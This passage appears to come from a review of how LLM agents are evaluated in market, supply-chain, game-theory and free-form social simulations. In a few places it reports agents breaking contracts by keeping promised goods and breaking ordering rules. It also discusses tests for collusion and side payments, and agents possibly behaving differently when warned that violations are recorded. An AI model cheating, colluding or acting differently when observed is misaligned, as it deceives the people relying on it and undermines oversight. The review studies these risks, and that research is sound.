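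Honest trade is best for the group, because when two agents each make a unit and swap, each has a net gain of 2. But Ng and Shen don't calculate the most that honest agents could earn, so it's unclear how close 1,556 is to the maximum. The ranking also depends on their choice of fees and penalties. A mediator that charged for its work or sometimes made mistakes might not come first.

### Stock, prices and slogans

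*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 20 models compete directly as retailers. Each starts with $22,500 and plays six rounds. In the first stage, retailers bid for eight products in a first-price auction with minimum prices. In the second, they set retail prices and write a slogan. A program compares the slogan with a hidden description of each buyer, who may care about thrift, ethics, fashion or quality. The closer the match, the more likely the buyer is to notice the retailer. The buyer then buys from the cheapest retailer they have noticed.

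| Model | Average profit over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $36,589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $26,104 |
| o3 | $13,368 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $10,619 |
| GPT-4o | $7,619 |
| Phi-4 | $7,565 |
| The other 14 models | −$58 to $3,402 |

The two Gemini models earned just over half of all profits. Most of the others roughly broke even and kept their starting money, so wealth was less concentrated than profit. Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid.

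Retailers' success depended mostly on getting stock. Profit correlated strongly with the share of demand a retailer filled (rank correlation 0.88) but only weakly with how well its slogans matched buyers (0.16). Retailers soon wrote similar slogans, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as imitation. The settings may also have made slogans matter less than intended. A buyer could notice all 20 retailers, so patient buyers may have seen most of them whatever their slogans.

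*Market-Bench* has no known optimum. The best bid depends on 19 rivals, and a slogan's value depends on the designers' mix of buyers and the program that measures similarity. The profits therefore rank these models against each other but don't show how well any of them played. Removing the two Gemini models might change the order of the rest. A scripted retailer that bid slightly above the minimum and added a fixed markup would be a useful baseline, but Zheng and colleagues didn't include one.

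### Real goods without assigned values

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees over Slack, with no fixed negotiation protocol. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these two runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

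Random assignment shows that the stronger model got better prices, even though the best possible outcome is unknown. But Anthropic didn't assign values to the goods, so nobody can calculate how much of the possible gain from trade the agents achieved. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and the price alone can't show whether that was a good purchase.

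## What can make the results mislead

Amar (November 2026), in *MANGO Arena*, set out to measure unstable ordering, rule-breaking and collusion in one simulated supply chain. The most useful findings concern errors in the experiment itself. The same errors could affect almost any test that sends prompts to a model and scores the replies.

### The same supply chain played twice

In MANGO Arena, a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier trade for 12 periods. Customers want about 12 units per period, and an order takes three periods to arrive. A program blocks and records any order that exceeds 60 units (one truckload) or costs more cash than the firm has. Firms can post short public messages, but the rules forbid side payments and deals that hurt customers. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock in period 5 and stops its production for three periods.

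Amar tested three small reasoning models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and two scripts. One script orders exactly what its customer ordered. The other follows a textbook rule and orders enough to bring stock plus goods on order up to a target. Each model and script played six games, one with the fire and one without for each of three random seeds that fixed customer demand. Each model made 288 decisions in total.

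Without the fire, no firm's orders varied more than demand under the first script. The textbook script's bullwhip ratio rose from 5.8 at the retailer to 40.9 at the supplier. The models' ratios ranged from 7 to 18 at the retailer and from 13 to 130 at the supplier. DeepSeek and Luna often ordered nothing for a period or two and then ordered a large batch, although batching saved no money.

In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's produced no usable answer. DeepSeek had reached its limit on output length, and Luna's requests had exceeded a limit of 20 per minute. Amar's program recorded each failure as an order of zero and a rule violation, so technical faults made the models look erratic and prone to breaking rules. Amar then tripled the output limit, slowed the requests and ran both models again. Seven of DeepSeek's requests still failed because the model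 used the entire output limit on hidden reasoning.

Luna's games with the fire had no failed requests in either round, but the results differed greatly. The table shows the bullwhip ratios of the two firms furthest from the customers.

| Demand seed | Factory, run 1 | Factory, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
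| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 99.4 | 36.2 | 85.4 |

The model's answers can vary between runs even when the seed, which fixes what customers buy, is the same. With the first seed, the supplier's ratio was 17 times higher in the second run than in the first. Each round alone would also have led to a different conclusion about how Luna handles a disruption. In the first round, the factory's average ratio was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, although failed requests affected some of the games without the fire. In the second round, the fire appeared to raise the ratio from 17.1 to 99.4.

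The supply chain amplifies small differences between answers, which Long and colleagues call agent bullwhip. Because games are short, a single large order can also distort the measure, which divides the variance of orders by the variance of customer demand. For example, eleven orders of 12 units and one of 60 have a variance of 176, so if demand has a variance of 4, the ratio is 44. Only broad conclusions held in both rounds, such as that DeepSeek's orders varied more than the textbook script's at every firm.

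MANGO Arena now records failed requests separately from decisions, along with each failure's cause, output length and any rate-limit delay. It reserves each request's maximum cost in advance so that parallel games can't exceed the budget. It also reports a reliability table beside each model's results and keeps old runs instead of overwriting them. Such records matter for other studies too, because a program's treatment of invalid answers can decide a model's score. Long and colleagues found that Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 percent of cases.

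The findings on rule-breaking are limited. Leaving out failed requests, the program blocked seven of GLM's decisions and one each of DeepSeek's and Luna's, nearly all for lack of cash. The textbook script averaged seven blocked orders per game in games with the fire, because it kept requesting impossible production and oversized deliveries. A count of violations therefore doesn't measure willingness to cheat. Amar's keyword search found no proposals for side payments, but it may have missed some wording, and the game has no way to transfer money. The prompt also warned agents that the program would record violations. Amar plans to test whether they behave differently without that warning.

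### How many runs a comparison needs

The beer games of Long and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough calculation. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 with a standard deviation of 1,772, or 45 percent of the average. Suppose a new prompt lowers the true average by 20 percent, about 785. If a researcher runs each prompt n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1,772 × √(2/n). To detect the improvement in 80 percent of such experiments, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives:

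runs per condition = 2 × 2.8² × (0.45 / 0.20)² ≈ 80

The same formula shows what smaller experiments can detect when costs vary this much.

| Runs per condition | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 100% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 80 | 20% |
| 320 | 10% |

Long and colleagues' 30 runs would detect a 20 percent improvement only about 40 percent of the time. Agents whose results vary less need fewer runs. The Qwen model had a coefficient of variation of 26 percent and would need 27 runs. With a spending limit, its coefficient fell to 12 percent, and it would need about six. The formula behind these run counts assumes that the averages are normally distributed, so it underestimates the number needed when samples are very small or a few runs are disastrously expensive.

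Using the same demand in both conditions helps, but it removes only the variation that comes from demand. A simple check is to run one condition twice, as Amar did, and compare the two averages. An effect no larger than the difference between those averages could easily be chance.

### Recognising the experiment

Smith's markets, the beer game and deferred acceptance are all probably in the models' training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) tested whether six recent models could recognize published LLM simulations by giving them each study's instructions and asking what the study was about. The models were right in 65 percent of cases overall and 62 percent for studies of markets and prices. The figure was 51 percent in an earlier pilot with older models, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the increase may partly reflect the choice of studies.

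A model can recognise an experiment without repeating its known result. Researchers disagree about this in the case of the naming game, in which randomly paired agents earn a reward for choosing the same name. Groups of people settle on one name without a leader, and so did groups of LLM agents. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that nobody can distinguish the LLM agents' result from models reproducing what they have read. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the LLM experiment, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. Changing the experiment is a better way to test whether a model is repeating a known result than asking the model.

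The mildest change is to rename things, as Horton and colleagues did when they replaced snow shovels with other goods. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game and called the two choices blue and yellow. This is sensible, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. To test for recall, the researcher also needs a version with the usual name for comparison.

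A researcher can also change the numbers, as Manning and colleagues did with their bidders' limit prices. Struski and colleagues kept Smith's original limits and his $2.00 equilibrium. Remembering that price should have helped their agents converge, so recall is unlikely to explain why they failed. If they had converged, recall would have been a serious concern.

The strictest test changes the rules so that the textbook answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried all three kinds of change on open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the usual ultimatum game, a player who refuses an offer gets nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third of the total. In Bin Tareaf's version, a player who refuses gets 40 points out of 100. A model that compares payoffs should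 then refuse offers of 33 or 37 points, while one that repeats the human pattern should accept them.

Testing models against copies of themselves can hide differences in how they respond to offers. When models received offers from their own copies, seven of nine never faced one between 30 and 40. The differences appeared only when Bin Tareaf gave every model the same schedule of offers. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, consistently refused offers up to 37 and accepted offers from 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it used the human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern.

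Another change made cooperation the better choice in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, people tend to defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds of the altered game but defected in 32 percent of final rounds, even though cooperation was still the better choice. A model's ability to name the games did not predict its behaviour in any of them.

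A third-price auction could similarly test bidding. The highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, and Shah and colleagues give the equilibrium bid as (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the bidder's value, where n is the number of bidders. With three bidders, that is twice the value, so an agent that had only memorised "bid your value" would bid half the equilibrium amount.

### The right direction with the wrong distribution

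An agent can reproduce an average human effect and still be a poor substitute for people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, October 2025) repeated nine operations-management experiments with 11 models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Research teams at several sites had recently rerun these experiments with people, so Zhang and colleagues could use actual human responses, whereas Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct them for auctions. Zhang and colleagues counted a finding as reproduced if the effect had the right direction and a p-value below 0.01. The table shows six of the nine experiments.

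| Finding in people | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Forecasters overreact to change in stable conditions and underreact in unstable ones | 11 of 11 |
| Manufacturers' demand reports are informative, and suppliers use them | 10 of 11 |
| Managers order too little of high-profit goods and too much of low-profit ones | 9 of 11 |
| Auction sellers set higher reserve prices when there are more bidders | 5 of 11 |
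| Sharing stock information steadies orders in the beer game | 2 of 11 |
| Shoppers treat waiting times as a sign of quality | 0 of 11 |

A perfect score can hide a large difference between people and a model. In the forecasting experiment, the best weight to put on the latest change was 0 in stable conditions and 0.94 in unstable ones. People's weights were 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4's were 0.16 and 0.33. Both count as underreacting in unstable conditions, but people's weight was close to the best one and GPT-4's was only about a third of it.

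Zhang and colleagues also compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half the people order 4 cases and half order 12, while every agent orders 8, the averages are equal but the distance is 4. They used the distance between groups of people at different sites as a benchmark. The gaps between models and people were sizeable in many experiments, even with the strongest models, partly because the spread of responses was wrong. If agents' answers vary too little, an effect also reaches statistical significance more easily, which makes the replication count look better.

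Adjusting a model's randomness settings narrowed the gap between its answers and people's more reliably than asking it to reason step by step. But settings tuned to one human dataset may not produce the right spread of answers in a new experiment, where the researcher has no human data to check them against.

The models had the most trouble when agents had to learn from each other's choices. In the waiting-time experiment, four shoppers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and earlier purchases lengthen the wait. If some shoppers may know the product's quality, a long wait suggests that it is good and a short wait suggests that it is bad. When some shoppers might know the quality, GPT-4's purchase rate at the shortest wait correctly fell from 100 to 12 percent, but GPT-4 did not treat longer waits as a sign of quality. DeepSeek-V3's purchase rate at a three-week wait, by contrast, rose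 from 1 to 89 percent, but it still bought at the shortest wait almost every time.

Some smaller models failed at an easier step. Informed shoppers played by Llama 3B knew the quality and only had to compare two payoffs, but they chose correctly 39 percent of the time. As a result, the other shoppers could learn little from waiting times. Scoring each role separately reveals such failures, which a single result for the market hides.

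Simulated choices can still be useful for prediction. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, trained a program on LLM agents' choices in a game about hotel recommendations. With enough simulated data, it predicted real people's choices more accurately than a program trained on human data. However, the probabilities it assigned were less reliable, and combining both kinds of data worked best.

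### Copies are not independent subjects

A hundred people bring a hundred different histories to an experiment, but a hundred copies of one model share the same training. If ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that copies of a model have in common, n copies are worth about this many independent subjects:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies of a model, ρ, is 0.1, 100 copies provide about as much information as nine independent subjects, and only about as much as two if ρ is 0.5. In Bin Tareaf's standard prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models, while repeated runs of most models differed little, so ρ is close to 1. More runs of one model will measure that model more precisely, but they provide almost no further information about language models in general.

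Copies of a model can also appear to behave socially without influencing each other. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, 24 agents chose from ten names, and six models reached a convention at the earliest point the program could detect one. In the five cases with detailed records, every pair matched from the start, always on the first name in the list. The program also replaced unreadable answers with that first name, much as MANGO Arena replaced failed requests with zero.

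Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The agents from those five models still agreed on one name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. A simple non-LLM version of the game takes a median of 2,076. So the list order had helped the agents match, and they also shared a preference for particular names.

In markets, researchers can similarly shuffle any list that all agents see and check whether copies of a model make the same choices when they cannot observe each other. If they do, agreement in the full market is not evidence of learning or coordination. Replacing some copies with other models then shows whether the result depends on all traders being alike. Giving each copy a different background in the prompt helps less, because the same model still produces the answers.

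### Sensitivity to the prompt

Bin Tareaf also changed the prompts while keeping the rules of each game the same. Presenting the same information differently, for example as a table instead of a sentence, significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what agents were told or how they were set up, for example by giving them a new persona or telling them to reason first, significantly changed behaviour in 56 of 111. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

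Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but presenting the matching task as a job-market story made GPT-5.2's matchings less stable, and one description of a second-price auction misled Claude Sonnet 5. Researchers can check for this by writing several equivalent prompts before the experiment, swapping the order of options, and reporting the results for each version, since a result that appears under only one wording supports conclusions only about that wording.

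Prompts can also steer agents toward the result being tested. *The PIMMUR Principles* used six models to check published prompts for unnecessary steering, and the models flagged about half of all prompts and 58 percent of those in market studies. These figures are rough because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and often objected to harmless personality descriptions. An instruction to maximise profit is part of the design when the experiment assigns payoffs, but an instruction to avoid price wars would be steering in a study of whether sellers compete. Rerunning the experiment without the suspect sentence would show how much the result depends on it.

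### Results that expire

Changing only the model to a newer one can reverse a result. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size, cooperated in every round. *Engineering Simplicity* limits its main findings to four named models.

A model can even change while its name stays the same. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both versions of each model were available under the same name, but their accuracy on some tasks differed greatly. Researchers should therefore record the exact version and the dates of the runs, and repeat a small part of the experiment before relying on an old result.

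Open models make exact repetition easier because researchers can store the model itself, which is partly why Bin Tareaf chose them. But to find out whether a result applies to the agents people use now, researchers still have to run the experiment again with those agents, as Fish and colleagues did when they repeated their GPT-4 pricing experiment with GPT-5.2.

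## What fixed rules add to free-form social simulation, and what they leave out

Bin Tareaf could change the payoffs of a game to check whether models were repeating a textbook answer. Many simulations with LLM agents are free-form social simulations, which have no payoffs to change. Each agent gets a persona (a short description of the character it plays), and the agents then talk and act as they choose. The researcher doesn't calculate a best result in advance.

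### From 25 agents to 10,000

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A program kept a growing list of everything each agent saw, did and heard. The whole list would not fit in a prompt, so the program picked the memories with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each memory by adding its recency, importance and relevance, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the agent last used the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. Two or three times a day, each agent also writes down general conclusions from its recent memories. It also makes a plan for the day,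 because without one it might eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and one.

Park and colleagues mainly measured believability. They interviewed the agents, and 100 people ranked the answers against those of three versions with parts of the memory switched off. The ranking also included answers by human crowdworkers, who had watched an agent's life and replied in its voice. The full version came first and the crowdworkers came fourth out of five. This ranking measures how convincingly the answers portray an invented character, but not whether a real person in that position would act the same way.

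Park and colleagues then let the town run for two game days. At the start, only one agent, Isabella, knew about the Valentine's Day party she was planning. By the end, 13 agents knew, and five of the 12 she had invited came. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

Later simulations are much larger, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows their growth to societies of a million agents. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. The agents have emotions, needs, money and relationships, and live in a simulated city with an economy. The researchers judge the simulator by whether it reproduces real findings on five topics, including political polarisation, universal basic income and hurricanes, which is a stricter standard than believability. But a match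 doesn't show that the agents acted for the same reasons as people, and published findings may have been in the model's training data.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

Seven of the agents invited to Isabella's party stayed away. When Park and colleagues asked them why, three, including a painter who was busy with a show, mentioned other commitments. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go. They may have forgotten, planned badly or never really wanted to go. An interview can't settle this, because the model can generate a plausible reason afterwards, whether or not it is the true one. If the prompt had set the value of the party at $10 for each guest and the value of any other activity at $3, staying away would have been a mistake.

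However, an assigned goal helps only if it is clear. Hoshino and colleagues also told their negotiating agents to consider compromising, so an agent that settled for its fourth choice may have bargained badly or followed its instructions.

### Knowing the best possible result

In Smith's double auction, researchers know the largest possible gain and can measure any shortfall, but they have no such benchmark for judging whether five guests out of 12 is a good turnout.

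Researchers can check some facts in free-form simulations. Park and colleagues asked agents whom they knew, searched the agents' memories for evidence, and found that 6 of 453 answers were invented. Fixed rules don't guarantee a known optimum; the retail competition that Zheng and colleagues ran, for example, had none.

### Changing one thing at a time

Manning and colleagues show how easily a researcher can misread the causes of events in an open-ended simulation. They had two GPT-4 agents bargain over a mug, and varied the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price independently. Both affected how long the conversation lasted.

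A researcher who had only the records of these conversations might think it reasonable to count a successful deal as another possible cause of their length. When Manning and colleagues did this with the same data, the budget and the minimum price no longer had a detectable effect. The budget also influences whether there is a deal, so comparing only conversations with the same outcome can hide its effect on length. In a simulated bail hearing, a standard search algorithm linked a defendant's past convictions to the bail amount but couldn't determine which caused which. Manning and colleagues knew the answer because they had set the convictions themselves.

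Free-form simulations also allow controlled experiments. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents personas and memories but no task. The agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B, could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, then tried other models and removed some of the channels. With only the public feed, the agents formed larger cliques and more lasting pairs.

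Formal tests, meanwhile, sometimes change two things at once, as when Jiang and colleagues gave beer-game agents new information and a new goal together.

### Comparing agents with people

In a formal test, people and agents can do the same task. Smith's students and the agents that Struski and colleagues tested had the same price limits, so their prices are comparable. Alisch and colleagues instead had to compare their agents' messages with a record of face-to-face contacts among people at a conference. The two networks were similar on several measures but differed in their lasting ties. Both the similarities and the difference are hard to interpret, because people at a conference meet in person and have sessions to attend.

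In practice, formal tests don't always have this advantage. Shah and colleagues, for example, had to reconstruct human bids. Researchers who simulate social media, by contrast, may have real records of how messages spread and opinions change, as Li and Tao (2026) note in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*.

### Connecting individual choices to the group's result

In Smith's market, the record of offers links each loss to particular traders' choices. This matters because more capable individuals don't always make a more successful group. GPT-5.4's markets, for example, did worse than those of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences. It also found that these effects don't change in proportion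 to group size, so a result from ten agents may not hold for a hundred.

Such links also exist in free-form simulations, but they are weaker. Alisch and colleagues used the model's internal activity to measure the emotions agents expressed when they first made contact. Pairs whose emotions were similar and unusually strong became lasting partners about 5.2 percent of the time, 1.24 times the usual rate of 4.2 percent. The difference is small, and it did not appear in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout.

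### Free talk with assigned goals

The table shows that researchers can score agents without restricting what they say.

| Experiment | How agents interact | Assigned preferences | What researchers can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville (Park and colleagues) | Open talk | None | Believability, spread of news |
| Online world (Alisch and colleagues) | Open messages | None | Shape and stability of the network |
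| Negotiated matching (Hoshino and colleagues) | Open messages | Ranking of partners | Stability, efficiency |
| Mug bargaining (Manning and colleagues) | Open talk | Price limits | Whether a profitable deal is made |
| Double auction (Struski and colleagues) | Prices only | Price limits | Efficiency |

Hoshino's agents negotiated in free text, but the researchers could still use the agents' assigned rankings to check each matching for stability. *Magentic Marketplace* also combined open-ended messages with assigned values. Researchers can score an outcome if they know what each agent is supposed to want and can tell what it got.

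The mug experiment also shows how personas can remove this clarity. If the buyer can pay $20 and the seller's minimum is $10, failing to agree wastes $10. But some sellers' personas included a strong emotional attachment to the mug. A seller that refuses $20 because of that attachment may be playing its part correctly, so the researcher again can't tell a mistake from a preference.

### What fixed rules leave out

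Real goals are seldom as clear as those in an experiment. A school-choice test supplies each family's ranking of schools, but a real family has to form one, and an agent that helps with the application may influence it. This test can't detect an agent that steers parents towards the wrong school.

A simulation with fixed rules also can't show how rules change. Traders in a double auction, for example, can't agree to replace it with another system, because the program accepts only prices. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025) contrasts earlier research on coordination under fixed rules with LLM agents that can negotiate, adapt their roles and develop new norms. To study how institutions arise, researchers need a setting in which agents can create them.

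A closed list of actions also hides any misconduct that isn't on the list, so an agent may have a clean record in a formal test because the program gave it no opportunity to cheat. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' study could not exchange messages, which ruled out an explicit price agreement. Agents in Amar's supply chain had no way to transfer money, so none could pay a bribe. Ng and Shen's traders could break contracts only because the program let them keep goods they had promised.

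Open settings allow more kinds of misconduct, but Manning and colleagues point out that researchers may have to search thousands of lines of unstructured text to find it. Researchers could combine the two methods by using a free-form simulation to discover a type of misconduct, then adding it to a formal test to measure how often agents choose it under different rules.

### The dispute over validation

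Critics of free-form simulation object mainly to how researchers check the results. Li and Tao point out that many papers present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, report little about how runs differ, and seldom compare results with a baseline. An agent can sound like a voter or a patient and still make decisions in a way that no real voter or patient would.

They also argue that the environment often determines the result. The same population may behave very differently under another voting rule or recommendation algorithm. If a simulation leaves out such rules and algorithms, researchers may attribute an effect to the agents' conversations when it comes from the institution. Gode and Sunder's random traders had already shown how much of a result can come from the institution, with almost no contribution from its participants.

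In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a group shows but its members alone do not. Only a few papers defined a clear way to measure it. Most described what the agents did and reported the most notable parts. La Malfa and colleagues question whether this behaviour is emergent or simply what powerful language models do.

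*Generative Agents* is one of their examples, which is a little unfair, because Park and colleagues did count who had heard the news, who knew whom and who came to the party. But they had no baseline for these counts. A script that repeated all its news to everyone it met might have spread word of the party just as far.

La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view, that open-ended simulations aren't meant to be benchmarks. Biologists learn about flocks of birds by watching them, and economists study market crashes that nobody planned. This is a good argument for using observation to find something worth explaining, but it doesn't justify relying on a single run, since a biologist can watch many flocks.

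In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) reply that the two sides ask complementary questions. La Malfa and colleagues want developers to train models for social interaction and use established methods from multi-agent systems research. Ferrarotti and colleagues want to know how models that already have social knowledge from their training behave in groups, whatever their design. But they also call for controlled experiments, causal analysis and new benchmarks, so they accept much of the criticism.

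Alisch and colleagues show that researchers can meet part of it without assigning goals. In all ten runs, agents contacted many others at first and later kept only a few lasting partners. Of 37 measures of the simulated world, 32 were stable across runs. Pairs that became lasting partners in at least four runs were also 1.9 times as common as chance would predict, even after allowing for how sociable each agent was. But the researchers found this only with their main combination of model and personas. Repeating a simulation can show that a result is typical of one set-up, but not that people, or even other models, would behave the same way.

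### From the test to real use

To show that a formal test predicts behaviour in deployment, researchers would need to score several agents in the test and record in advance how they expect them to rank in deployment. They would then assign the same agents to real users at random and check whether the ranking held. Each agent would need the same model version, prompt and tools in both settings. Users would also have to state beforehand what they wanted, such as the most they would pay, so that the real task could be scored.

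The experiments by Shah, Hoshino, Struski, Long and their colleagues don't include this second stage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* included part of it, since the company randomly assigned two models to real users. But a ranking of two models is weak evidence of transfer, because a test with no predictive value would rank them correctly half the time. It would rank five models correctly only once in 120 times.

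A finding by Alisch and colleagues suggests that a test's format can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. In earlier studies, LLM agents chose partners from a list of candidates and their attributes, and strongly preferred partners like themselves. Alisch and colleagues instead left 50 agents to find each other. These agents showed no preference for others from their own region, and connected pairs were only slightly more alike in personality than other pairs. Alisch and colleagues think a list of attributes naturally leads agents to choose by attributes. The studies also differed in other ways, so a cleaner test would give the same 50 agents such a list and see whether their choices changed.

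Formal tests may also miss the effects of memory, because many start each run with a new agent, while a deployed agent may collect notes for months. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents and gave them personality tests. An agent with another's memories moved about 60 percent of the way towards the other's results, slightly further than when it received the other's persona instead. All 20 swaps involved the same authoritarian character, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Still, an agent that bids well at first may bid differently after months of storing memories of its negotiations.

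Alisch and colleagues tested frozen copies of their agents outside the running world, so the tests could not affect what happened in it. A company could do the same with a purchasing agent. Every month, it could run a fresh copy through the same auction and compare the copy's scores with the prices the working agent obtained.
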